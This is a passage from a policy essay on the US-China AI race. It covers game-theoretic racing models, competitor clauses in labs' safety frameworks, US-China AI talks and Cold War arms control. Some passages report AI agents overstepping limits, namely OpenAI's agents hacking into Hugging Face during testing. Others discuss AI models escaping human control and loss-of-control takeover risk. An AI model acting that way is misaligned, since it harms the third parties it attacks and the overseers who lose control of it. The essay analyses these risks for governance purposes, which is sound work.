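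| 40% | 70 | 40 | −24 | −44 | Be cautious, whatever the rival does |

Both states always do better if both are cautious than if both race. But when p is below 0.2, racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. At p = 0.1, for example, both race and get 34 each, instead of the 70 each would get if both were cautious. When p is between 0.2 and about 0.27, each state should match the other, so both will be cautious if each trusts the other to be. Above that, a state should be cautious even if its rival races.

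The answer changes a lot if losing is worse. Suppose losing is worth −100 because the loser expects to live under a permanent dictatorship. A state facing a racing rival should then race unless p is above about 0.67. But if the rival is cautious, the state should still be cautious whenever p is above 0.2. So a state might rightly refuse to start a race with a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, but join the same race if its rival had already started.

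A state's best choice also depends on whether holding back alone makes the world any safer. If one state racing is as dangerous as two, a state gains nothing by holding back while its rival races, however high the risk. But if its rival holds back, it should too, as long as p is above 0.1.

Katja Grace makes this point without the arithmetic in a 2023 essay in TIME. Grace argues that the right choice depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace later compared AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

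Nobody knows the real value of p. In a survey that Grace ran in 2022, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. They were not asked about a race, and a race could make the danger greater. In the example, both states still race when the risk is 10 percent, and as a result they lose about half of what they could have had.

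States may also disagree about the risk. If one government puts it at 10 percent and another at 40 percent, the first will race whatever the second does. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides for everybody because any party can go ahead alone.

In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes a writer who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. This is the extreme case, where even one racer makes disaster nearly certain. Mateusz adds that AI could be capable enough to destabilise civilisation without being reliable enough to give any country control over the others, in which case racing would bring most of the danger and little of the benefit.

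### Why speed could make AI harder to control

Rendall and colleagues think racing to superintelligence carries a "triple risk" of defeat, war and loss of control over the AI. They consider loss of control the worst, since it could end in extinction, in which case neither country would have won anything.

They argue that a race would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It would also move money and researchers from safety to capability, make the two countries less willing to work together on safety, and encourage secrecy, so the public would hear less about the dangers. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AGI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, a careless one could build AGI first.

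*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Unless safety research speeds up by the same amount, they will know less about how to control AI when each new level of capability arrives.

The paper discusses a good reply from supporters of racing, which is that safety researchers may need very capable models, both to study and to help with the research. They can't learn much about strong models from weak ones, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Amodei gives a similar reason for having opposed a pause in 2023.

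Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety research is of little use to a developer that can't stop. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the AI it has built is less capable than the most capable AI it knows how to control. Much current safety research consists of tests that can warn a developer when it is about to exceed that limit. But a developer committed to moving as fast as its rivals will ignore the warning.

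Technical research also would not address other dangers. Someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI systems that they lost control without any system disobeying. Preventing either outcome requires laws and institutions, which take a long time to build however fast AI improves.

The paper is less convincing about whether restraint is in a country's own interest. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing although both would prefer that neither did. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper then lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even a winner may not be able to dominate its rival. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant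 strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense of the term, because racing is never the worse choice with the new numbers. A country gets 3 against a restrained rival whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the dangers may be greater than these numbers suggest, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Their case depends more on the claims that no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so. They cite evidence that China was not racing to AGI. They also suggest influencing a rival through agreements backed by inspections and sanctions, and perhaps through threats to sabotage a dangerous project. But they warn that threats could lead to war and would work only for a while, because better algorithms would eventually let a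 country do without the large data centres that make easy targets. Their argument against racing is therefore strongest while a government can still affect its rival's decision.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Most leading developers publish safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards those abilities require. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a paper for GovAI, a research group in London. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and under at least six of the frameworks, the developer judges a model's risk partly by comparing it with other developers' models.

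In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism.

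Other companies' clauses are vaguer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept an option to relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model.

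If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, another company may achieve little by having its own model refuse. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company often can't tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. In May 2025, Anthropic was not even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

Matching a careless competitor can also add to the danger. More people receive bad medical advice if two popular chatbots give it than if one does. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. Small reductions in safety that each look harmless also add up if every company makes them. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the competitor on safety sets a minimum, but the least careful company determines how low that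 minimum is.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

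In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that can largely automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to at least match them, and to delay if necessary. But it makes no firm promise to stop in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

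Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a "rather negative" initial reaction, but notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular risk reports on its models. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers carry on, has not yet arisen. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakened a promise, but it does not show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous.

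### Have developers actually cut corners?

The evidence about what developers have done is patchier. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews may be less thorough, but automated tests could account for some of the time saved. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group the Midas Project, accuses OpenAI of evading its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The Midas Project says that companies across the industry tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

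OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that OpenAI did not keep the promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew the company well, but he blamed its interest in products rather than a race, and companies without close competitors neglect safety too.

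There is also evidence on the other side. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It now monitors its models in most uses, inside and outside the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power.

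OpenAI has said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It argues that a lab can fall behind if it holds back alone, and it wants all labs to accept the same limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Still, the pause shows that a leading lab can stop for a while despite competition, at least after a serious and embarrassing accident. It would be more reassuring if a lab stopped for that long because of a warning sign.

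### Is the pressure coming from China?

The competitor clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from OpenAI and Anthropic refer to "another frontier AI model developer" or "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem", without mentioning China. That competitor could be Chinese but could just as easily be American. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Williams and colleagues examined, the company would have responded to a careless competitor partly by asking the US government to regulate. This would be a sensible response to an American competitor but would do little about a Chinese one.

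An American lab can lose customers, investors and researchers to another American lab within weeks. Competition between these labs would therefore push them to cut corners even if China had no AI industry. A law that bound all of them equally would remove much of that pressure.

China affects this in two ways. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, and anyone can download these and remove the safeguards. Under its framework, Microsoft compares its models with open ones, so a capable Chinese release could lead Microsoft to conclude that its own model adds little danger. Opponents can also cite China as an argument against the law that would relieve American companies of the pressure they put on each other, and that argument is stronger when the American lead is small.

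The race with China may therefore have affected safety mostly indirectly so far, by making it harder to end the race between American companies. The size of this effect depends on how many safety laws would have passed without the China argument, which nobody has measured. If the American government took over AI development to beat China, commercial pressure would fall and the pressure from China would become direct.

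### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner replies that the United States should race because a country with a long lead can stop and make its AI safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because in it the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead when everyone knows who is ahead. Anthropic similarly promises in its policy to delay if it is clearly ahead.

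But speeding up may not lengthen a lab's lead if its rival speeds up too. Suppose that an American lab would reach a dangerous level of capability in four years and a Chinese lab in four and a half. If the American lab doubles its speed and the Chinese lab doesn't react, the American lab gets there in two years and has two and a half years to work on safety before the Chinese lab catches up. If the Chinese lab also doubles its speed, the American lead shrinks from six months to three, and the world has two years to prepare instead of four.

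Slowing the rival down, through better security at American labs or tighter chip controls, could lengthen the lead without making dangerous AI arrive sooner. This makes Anthropic's combination of export controls and slower development more consistent than it may seem. But such measures could also make the rival more hostile. In the model, doubling the leader's advantage does not improve safety if enmity also doubles.

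The leader must also be willing to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has aimed for "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A later government might behave differently. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the United States would get China to accept its safety rules without a war. And an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator inside the United States, the same danger that Aschenbrenner fears from China.

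The fastest way to a decisive lead is AI that improves itself, but *Against racing to AGI* points out that people are most likely to lose control of AI while it is doing so. A country can dominate its rivals with AI only if it controls that AI, so increasing its lead this quickly also reduces the chance that anyone can use it.

The reply works best for a country that already has a long lead and commits in advance to using part of it for safety work. Current estimates of the American lead range from a few months to a year, and the leading American companies are even closer to each other. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a short lead can leave time for some safety work, but Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough for six months of it.

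### Would customers punish an unsafe developer?

Competition can also reward safety. Williams and colleagues note that a company with a good safety record may earn a "trust premium", which helps it win customers, partners and skilled staff. It may also meet future regulations more easily, and it suffers less damage to its reputation if something goes wrong. A bank choosing a model to handle customer accounts has good reason to pay more for one that rarely misbehaves.

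This works best for harms that customers can see and would suffer themselves. A customer can notice that a chatbot invents facts or leaks data, but can't easily tell whether it would help an expert make a biological weapon. If it did, most of the victims would be other people, so the customer has little reason to pay extra to prevent it. The hacking of Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, before customers could choose whether to use them.

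### Is it better to have a careful developer in front?

Anthropic gives another reason to keep up. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. This argument holds if the careful developer is much safer than those that would replace it and its presence doesn't make the others go faster.

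Both conditions are hard to check from inside a company. Grace compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob" and that Bob might go anyway. Bob can reason the same way. In the model with two bitter enemies, adding more teams of the same kind raises the chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability. If µ is 1, going from four teams to five raises it from 75 to 80 percent. A safer newcomer might lower the risk, but only if it could win without copying the others.

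A careful developer can also help by influencing others. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and two years later a dozen other organisations had published their own. Governments and researchers were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Anthropic may also have influenced others to loosen their commitments. Its original policy let it relax its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency. It widened that exception in October 2024, and by the following April both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added competitor clauses of their own.

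## Does race talk prevent cooperation between the United States and China?

Race talk does not prevent all cooperation. American officials have described an AI race with China for nine years, and the Trump administration still began talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI in September 2026. Critics have a stronger case that race talk limits what the two governments will agree to and could eventually create the race it describes.

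### How talk could start a race

The idea that talk could start a race builds on the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. Two states can end up in one even if neither wants to attack, because each sees the other's precautions as a threat and responds with its own.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress alarms the neighbours less than a tank division because a fortress can't move. AI is more like the tanks, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which use its owner intends.

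Race talk affects how a rival interprets ambiguous actions. Chinese officials might see a huge new American data centre as an ordinary business investment, but they are less likely to if the American government has just announced that it is racing for global dominance. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and all withdraw their money.

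To show that this is happening with AI, critics need evidence that Chinese leaders hear American race talk, believe it, and change their policies because of it.

### Do Chinese leaders hear it and believe it?

The Trump administration released its AI plan in July 2025, just as the World AI Conference was gathering in Shanghai. The plan's first line declares a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a specialist at New America who was at the conference, told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

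That is a single second-hand remark, and the speaker may have wanted milder American language anyway. But supporters of AI regulation in Washington would recognise the problem it describes. Anyone in Beijing who proposes slowing AI down has to explain why the Americans wouldn't pull ahead.

It is harder to establish what Chinese leaders believe. Before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the Trump administration's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage. They interpreted even an invitation to discuss shared risks as a move in a race. But state media publish what the government wants people to believe, which may differ from what its leaders privately believe.

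The same commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and within two months it did. This makes it hard to separate the effect of American words from that of American actions. A Chinese official who had never heard an American speech about AI could still conclude from four years of chip controls that Washington wanted to hold China back.

### Has China changed course?

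The main evidence that China has responded comes from Jinghan Zeng, who argued in 2022 that Beijing uses security language about AI to mobilise people at home. He and Heeks report that this language is partly a response to similar American talk. Each government can then use the other's warnings to support its own.

Zeng's argument supports the critics only in part. If Beijing uses security language to get its own officials and companies to act, it would have a reason to do so even if no American had ever mentioned a race. American senators do something similar when they attach the word "China" to a spending request. Much of the American talk was also a reaction to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, which complicates the critics' argument.

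The boldest version of the prophecy, that talk of a race would cause one, has not come true. Beijing still shows little sign of racing to AGI, possibly because most of its influential advisers doubt AGI is close. If that is why race talk has had so little effect, it could become much more dangerous once they change their minds.

Race talk has probably influenced China mainly through American policy. Fear of losing a race helped persuade Biden's officials to restrict chip exports, and the restrictions gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies further towards self-sufficiency. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips "as they try to build out their own chip stack".

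This looks like a security dilemma, since Washington took a step it considered defensive and China responded in a way that reduces American influence over it. But China was investing heavily in chips before the controls, and the controls would have had much the same effect if Washington had announced them in mild language. Criticising race talk might still help by changing what American officials do, but it would achieve much less if they only described the same policies more politely.

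### Scientists and senators

Race talk has a more direct effect on people who seek cooperation between the two countries. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

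A well-known senator can survive such attacks, but a young researcher who needs a visa or an official who needs a security clearance has more reason to avoid the next panel. The attacks did not stop official contact, however, and within months Bessent himself had become the administration's main public advocate of talks with China.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. No other pair of countries produced as many joint papers. But the number grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest rise of the period. Race talk had been common for three years by then, so it had not stopped researchers from working together. It may have contributed to the slowdown, but closed borders during the pandemic and the US government's China Initiative, which investigated scientists with links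 to China, may have contributed too. The figures end in 2021, before the 2022 chip controls.

Governments have also restricted joint research for specific security reasons. He and Heeks describe a 2019 hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which concluded that civilian academic work with China could help the Chinese military. The concern was reasonable, because China has a policy of moving technology between civilian and military users. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their main agreement on scientific cooperation but limited it to basic research, leaving out the development of sensitive technologies such as AI.

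He and Heeks also cite studies predicting that a split between the two research communities would slow innovation in both countries. If so, restricting joint research slows American innovation too, and even in a race the restrictions are worthwhile only if they slow China more.

### Where the official talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations that year. These steps came after Washington had begun restricting chip sales to China and American politicians of both parties had begun talking about a race.

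The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place that September as part of wider trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the Chinese text with the White House's, which is nearly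 identical but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

Trump was less willing than Xi to discuss limits on AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards to keep the technology "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the best evidence that belief in a race limits cooperation, because the president himself gave American leadership as a reason. But his officials were more flexible in private, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly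 talking AI guardrails* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the agreement goes well beyond the one on nuclear weapons in 2024. But in the same interview, Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A commander who launched a swarm of drones and let them choose their own targets would comply with the second version but might violate the first. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

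The incident channel is similarly vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be more useful than a hotline because it might prevent incidents. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own session in November, as planned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

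The US government tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still went ahead. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement, and in the same interview called for American labs to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So American officials can negotiate about AI and talk about a race in the same week. But the two countries' agreements so far are modest, and none requires either country to slow down.

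### What the Cold War suggests

The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements while competing openly, and those agreements went much further. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 they limited missile defences and the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles. They had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other for most of this period.

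Some evidence suggests that words mattered. In June 1963 President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes towards the Soviet Union, and the two countries signed the test ban eight weeks later. But in the same speech he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, so he offered the Soviets more than a change of tone.

The events of 1983 suggest that actions matter more than rhetoric. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" that March, yet talks on missiles in Europe continued until November, when Soviet negotiators walked out as new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany. Reagan signed the 1987 treaty with a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons.

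The Cold War agreements worked best where each side could check on the other. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite and detect a nuclear explosion in the air with distant instruments. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell such tests from earthquakes. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

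AI is harder to check than missiles. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a model to read X-rays or to attack power grids. Anyone with access to a trained model can also copy it. A treaty limiting AI capabilities might therefore have the same weakness as the one on biological weapons, unless inspectors could see what the computers were doing.

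### Would different words change anything?

A sceptic can argue that race talk is mostly a symptom of conflicts that would continue even if every American official stopped saying "race". The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Each spies on the other, and Bessent says that attackers are using Chinese models against American systems.

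The United States and China tried more cooperative language at their May 2026 summit, where they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* calls the phrase a new attempt by China to describe the relationship, and notes that the White House repeated it. The AI dialogue and tighter chip controls both followed. The new language may have made the talks easier to arrange, but it did not stop the United States from pursuing what it saw as its interests.

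Whether reassurance can work depends on what each country wants. If both mainly want to be safe, some of their mistrust is mistaken, and better communication can reduce it. If either wants to dominate the other, the mistrust is justified, and friendly words might only make its rival careless. Critics of race talk tend to assume that both mainly want safety, while Aschenbrenner and Amodei put more weight on the possibility that China wants to dominate. China's behaviour on AGI so far fits the critics' assumption better, but its claim to Taiwan is a real conflict that different language would not remove.

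The sceptic's argument is strongest against ambitious agreements, such as a joint limit on training, because neither side could safely rely on the other's promise. It is weaker against measures that need no verification. A country that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent may also protect itself, since the agent could come back. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons even if the other does not. Race talk can still make officials afraid to propose such measures. It can also discourage a government from adopting safeguards at home, as Trump's remark about guardrails suggests.

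### A stag hunt instead of a race

Some critics want to replace the race with a metaphor that makes the benefits of cooperation easier to see. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, prefer the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone, but they must work together to catch a stag, which would feed them both better. They hunt the stag if each expects the other to help, but settle for a rabbit each if either has doubts.

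In this game, the choice to cooperate depends on trust. If a hunter's share of the stag is worth four rabbits, joining the hunt is the better choice when the other hunter is more than 25 percent likely to join. If the share is worth only 1.25 rabbits, that likelihood has to be above 80 percent. Race talk could do real damage in the second case, because even a small loss of trust might end the hunt.

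Babic and Wong argue that AI fits the stag hunt because one country can use it without leaving less for others. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, for instance. That is true of the software but not of military superiority, which only one side can have. And if the gain from racing alone is large enough and the risk of disaster low enough, each state may do better by racing whatever its rival does, in which case trust would not be enough to stop the race. The stag hunt therefore fits accident prevention well, since both countries want the same thing there, but it fits the competition for military power poorly.

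Another option is for the two countries to keep competing, but to judge who leads by whose AI is more reliable. Civil aviation already works partly this way. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within about a day, and dozens of countries did the same before the United States did. American regulators lost some of their authority because they looked slow to protect passengers. If governments judged AI the same way, Washington and Beijing would each have a reason to prove their companies' systems were safe.

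They would need trusted tests to do this, and those hardly exist yet. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese government institute invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Participants at an expert meeting that month generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to governments' own AI safety institutes. The tests would also have to cover dangers that ordinary buyers can't see, or countries would compete to make chatbots polite and neglect the risk of catastrophe.

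### The rest of the world

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge anthology by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), also looks for other ways to understand AI's place in world politics. Its contributors include Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, and Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy. Aleksei Turobov, who leads research for the project behind the anthology, thinks even careful comparisons of the United States and China overlook what everyone else is doing.

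Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. His team found the bodies converging on similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for what algorithms do, protecting data and helping workers adapt. The team had expected competition between the great powers to drive the bodies apart. They reached these priorities separately because they faced similar problems, so Turobov expects the agreement to survive political quarrels better than a negotiated treaty would.

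The bodies still use different methods to make AI decisions open to challenge. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) emphasises human officials with final authority. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture. Turobov calls these approaches "functionally equivalent" and argues that countries should accept each other's rules if they protect people equally well, even if they look different.

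That is a sensible way to cooperate, but policy documents can't show that the protection is equal in practice. Telling a woman that an algorithm rejected her loan application doesn't help her much unless an official can overturn the decision. It is also easier to agree that AI should be accountable than to agree on who may build a dangerous model.

Turobov would start cooperation with practical problems such as climate adaptation and preparing for pandemics. He cites Covid-19, when governments deployed AI systems within months and turned what they learned into lasting rules. The example also shows how hard cooperation can be for the United States and China, which spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for it.

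Smaller countries have some influence because they can deal with both sides. ASEAN works with the United States on technical standards, with China on its plan for global AI governance, and with India on infrastructure. He and Heeks describe a South Korean plan to build a complete national AI industry and offer its approach to countries wary of depending on either power.

But Washington and Beijing are also organising other countries into separate groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The two powers also disagree about the United Nations. China wants it to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through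 inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while the United States sent only a working-level official to speak at the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July.

The wider group of countries can't settle the most dangerous questions without the United States and China. A scientific panel for the United Nations, which Tanner and colleagues cite, found that the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Other governments may not put those questions first. When the UN asked for views before its dialogue, governments ranked building up their own AI abilities highest, while most other groups ranked safety highest. These other governments have influence mainly as customers. If enough of them required the same safety tests before buying a model, American and Chinese developers would both have a reason to pass them.

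## What does the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI leave out?

The race narrative often includes the moral claim that democracies must build the most powerful AI before dictatorships do. In July 2024, Sam Altman asked in *The Washington Post* whether the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would shape the future of AI, and wrote that there was "no third option". Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies that October. When Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025, it said that "democracies should lead in AI development". In January 2026, Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might soon design its own successors and give the leader a runaway advantage. He wanted to make sure that no authoritarian country "gets to this loop first".

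"Democratic AI" can mean AI built by a company in a democracy, AI that behaves in line with democratic values, or AI that voters control through their laws and representatives. Critics say that the contrast with authoritarian AI blurs these meanings. It makes an American company's lead look like a lead for democracy, and the abuse of power look like a foreign problem. As a result, they say, few people ask who would control a decisive AI system at home.

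### What China's record shows

The best argument for the contrast is what the Chinese government already does. It has used AI to watch and repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and it requires chatbots to respect "core socialist values". It also pursues its critics overseas. *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), a speech by the US Justice Department's then head of national security, described a Chinese campaign to force certain people living in America to return to China. Prosecutors alleged that China's agents threatened one man's daughter on social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him that his family would be harmed if he stayed.

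Some American beliefs about Chinese surveillance are wrong. Shazeda Ahmed, who interviewed people in China about the country's social credit system, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that many Americans thought every Chinese citizen had a morality score. She instead found a system of blacklists. A judge could blacklist someone who broke an administrative rule and then missed a court date, and airlines and high-speed railways received the list. City governments worried about exceeding their authority by punishing people twice, and did not trust technology companies' data. The blacklists still give the state a lot of power over people, but it has less control than many Americans believed.

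China's record is a good reason not to want its government to dominate other countries with AI, but it gives us less reason to expect an American victory to help people in China. Amodei himself worries that several powers could each have strong AI, unable to overpower one another but still able to repress their own people. The Chinese police don't need the world's best model to recognise faces in a crowd. Tighter chip controls might make mass surveillance more expensive, but an American lead of a year or two would not end it.

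### Is a company's lead a democracy's lead?

In May 2025, OpenAI started a programme to help other countries build what it called "democratic AI". Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI and the US government can reply that the Emirates would otherwise buy from China, and that an American company can set conditions on how customers use its models. This argument is about American influence, and it would also apply if the United States were not a democracy.

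Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres as a danger, because their governments could seize the computers and run powerful AI on them. He notes that companies from democracies often build those data centres. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic itself in 2025. This matters much less than a data centre in Qatar would, because a small investor does not control the company's models.

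Chip sales to China show the same gap between companies' interests and the cause of democracy. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) distinguishes the security officials who truly believe in a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism from the business leaders who have often supported them. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, successfully lobbied President Trump to let the company resume selling its H20 chip to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", which may be a clever commercial strategy but has little to do with democracy.

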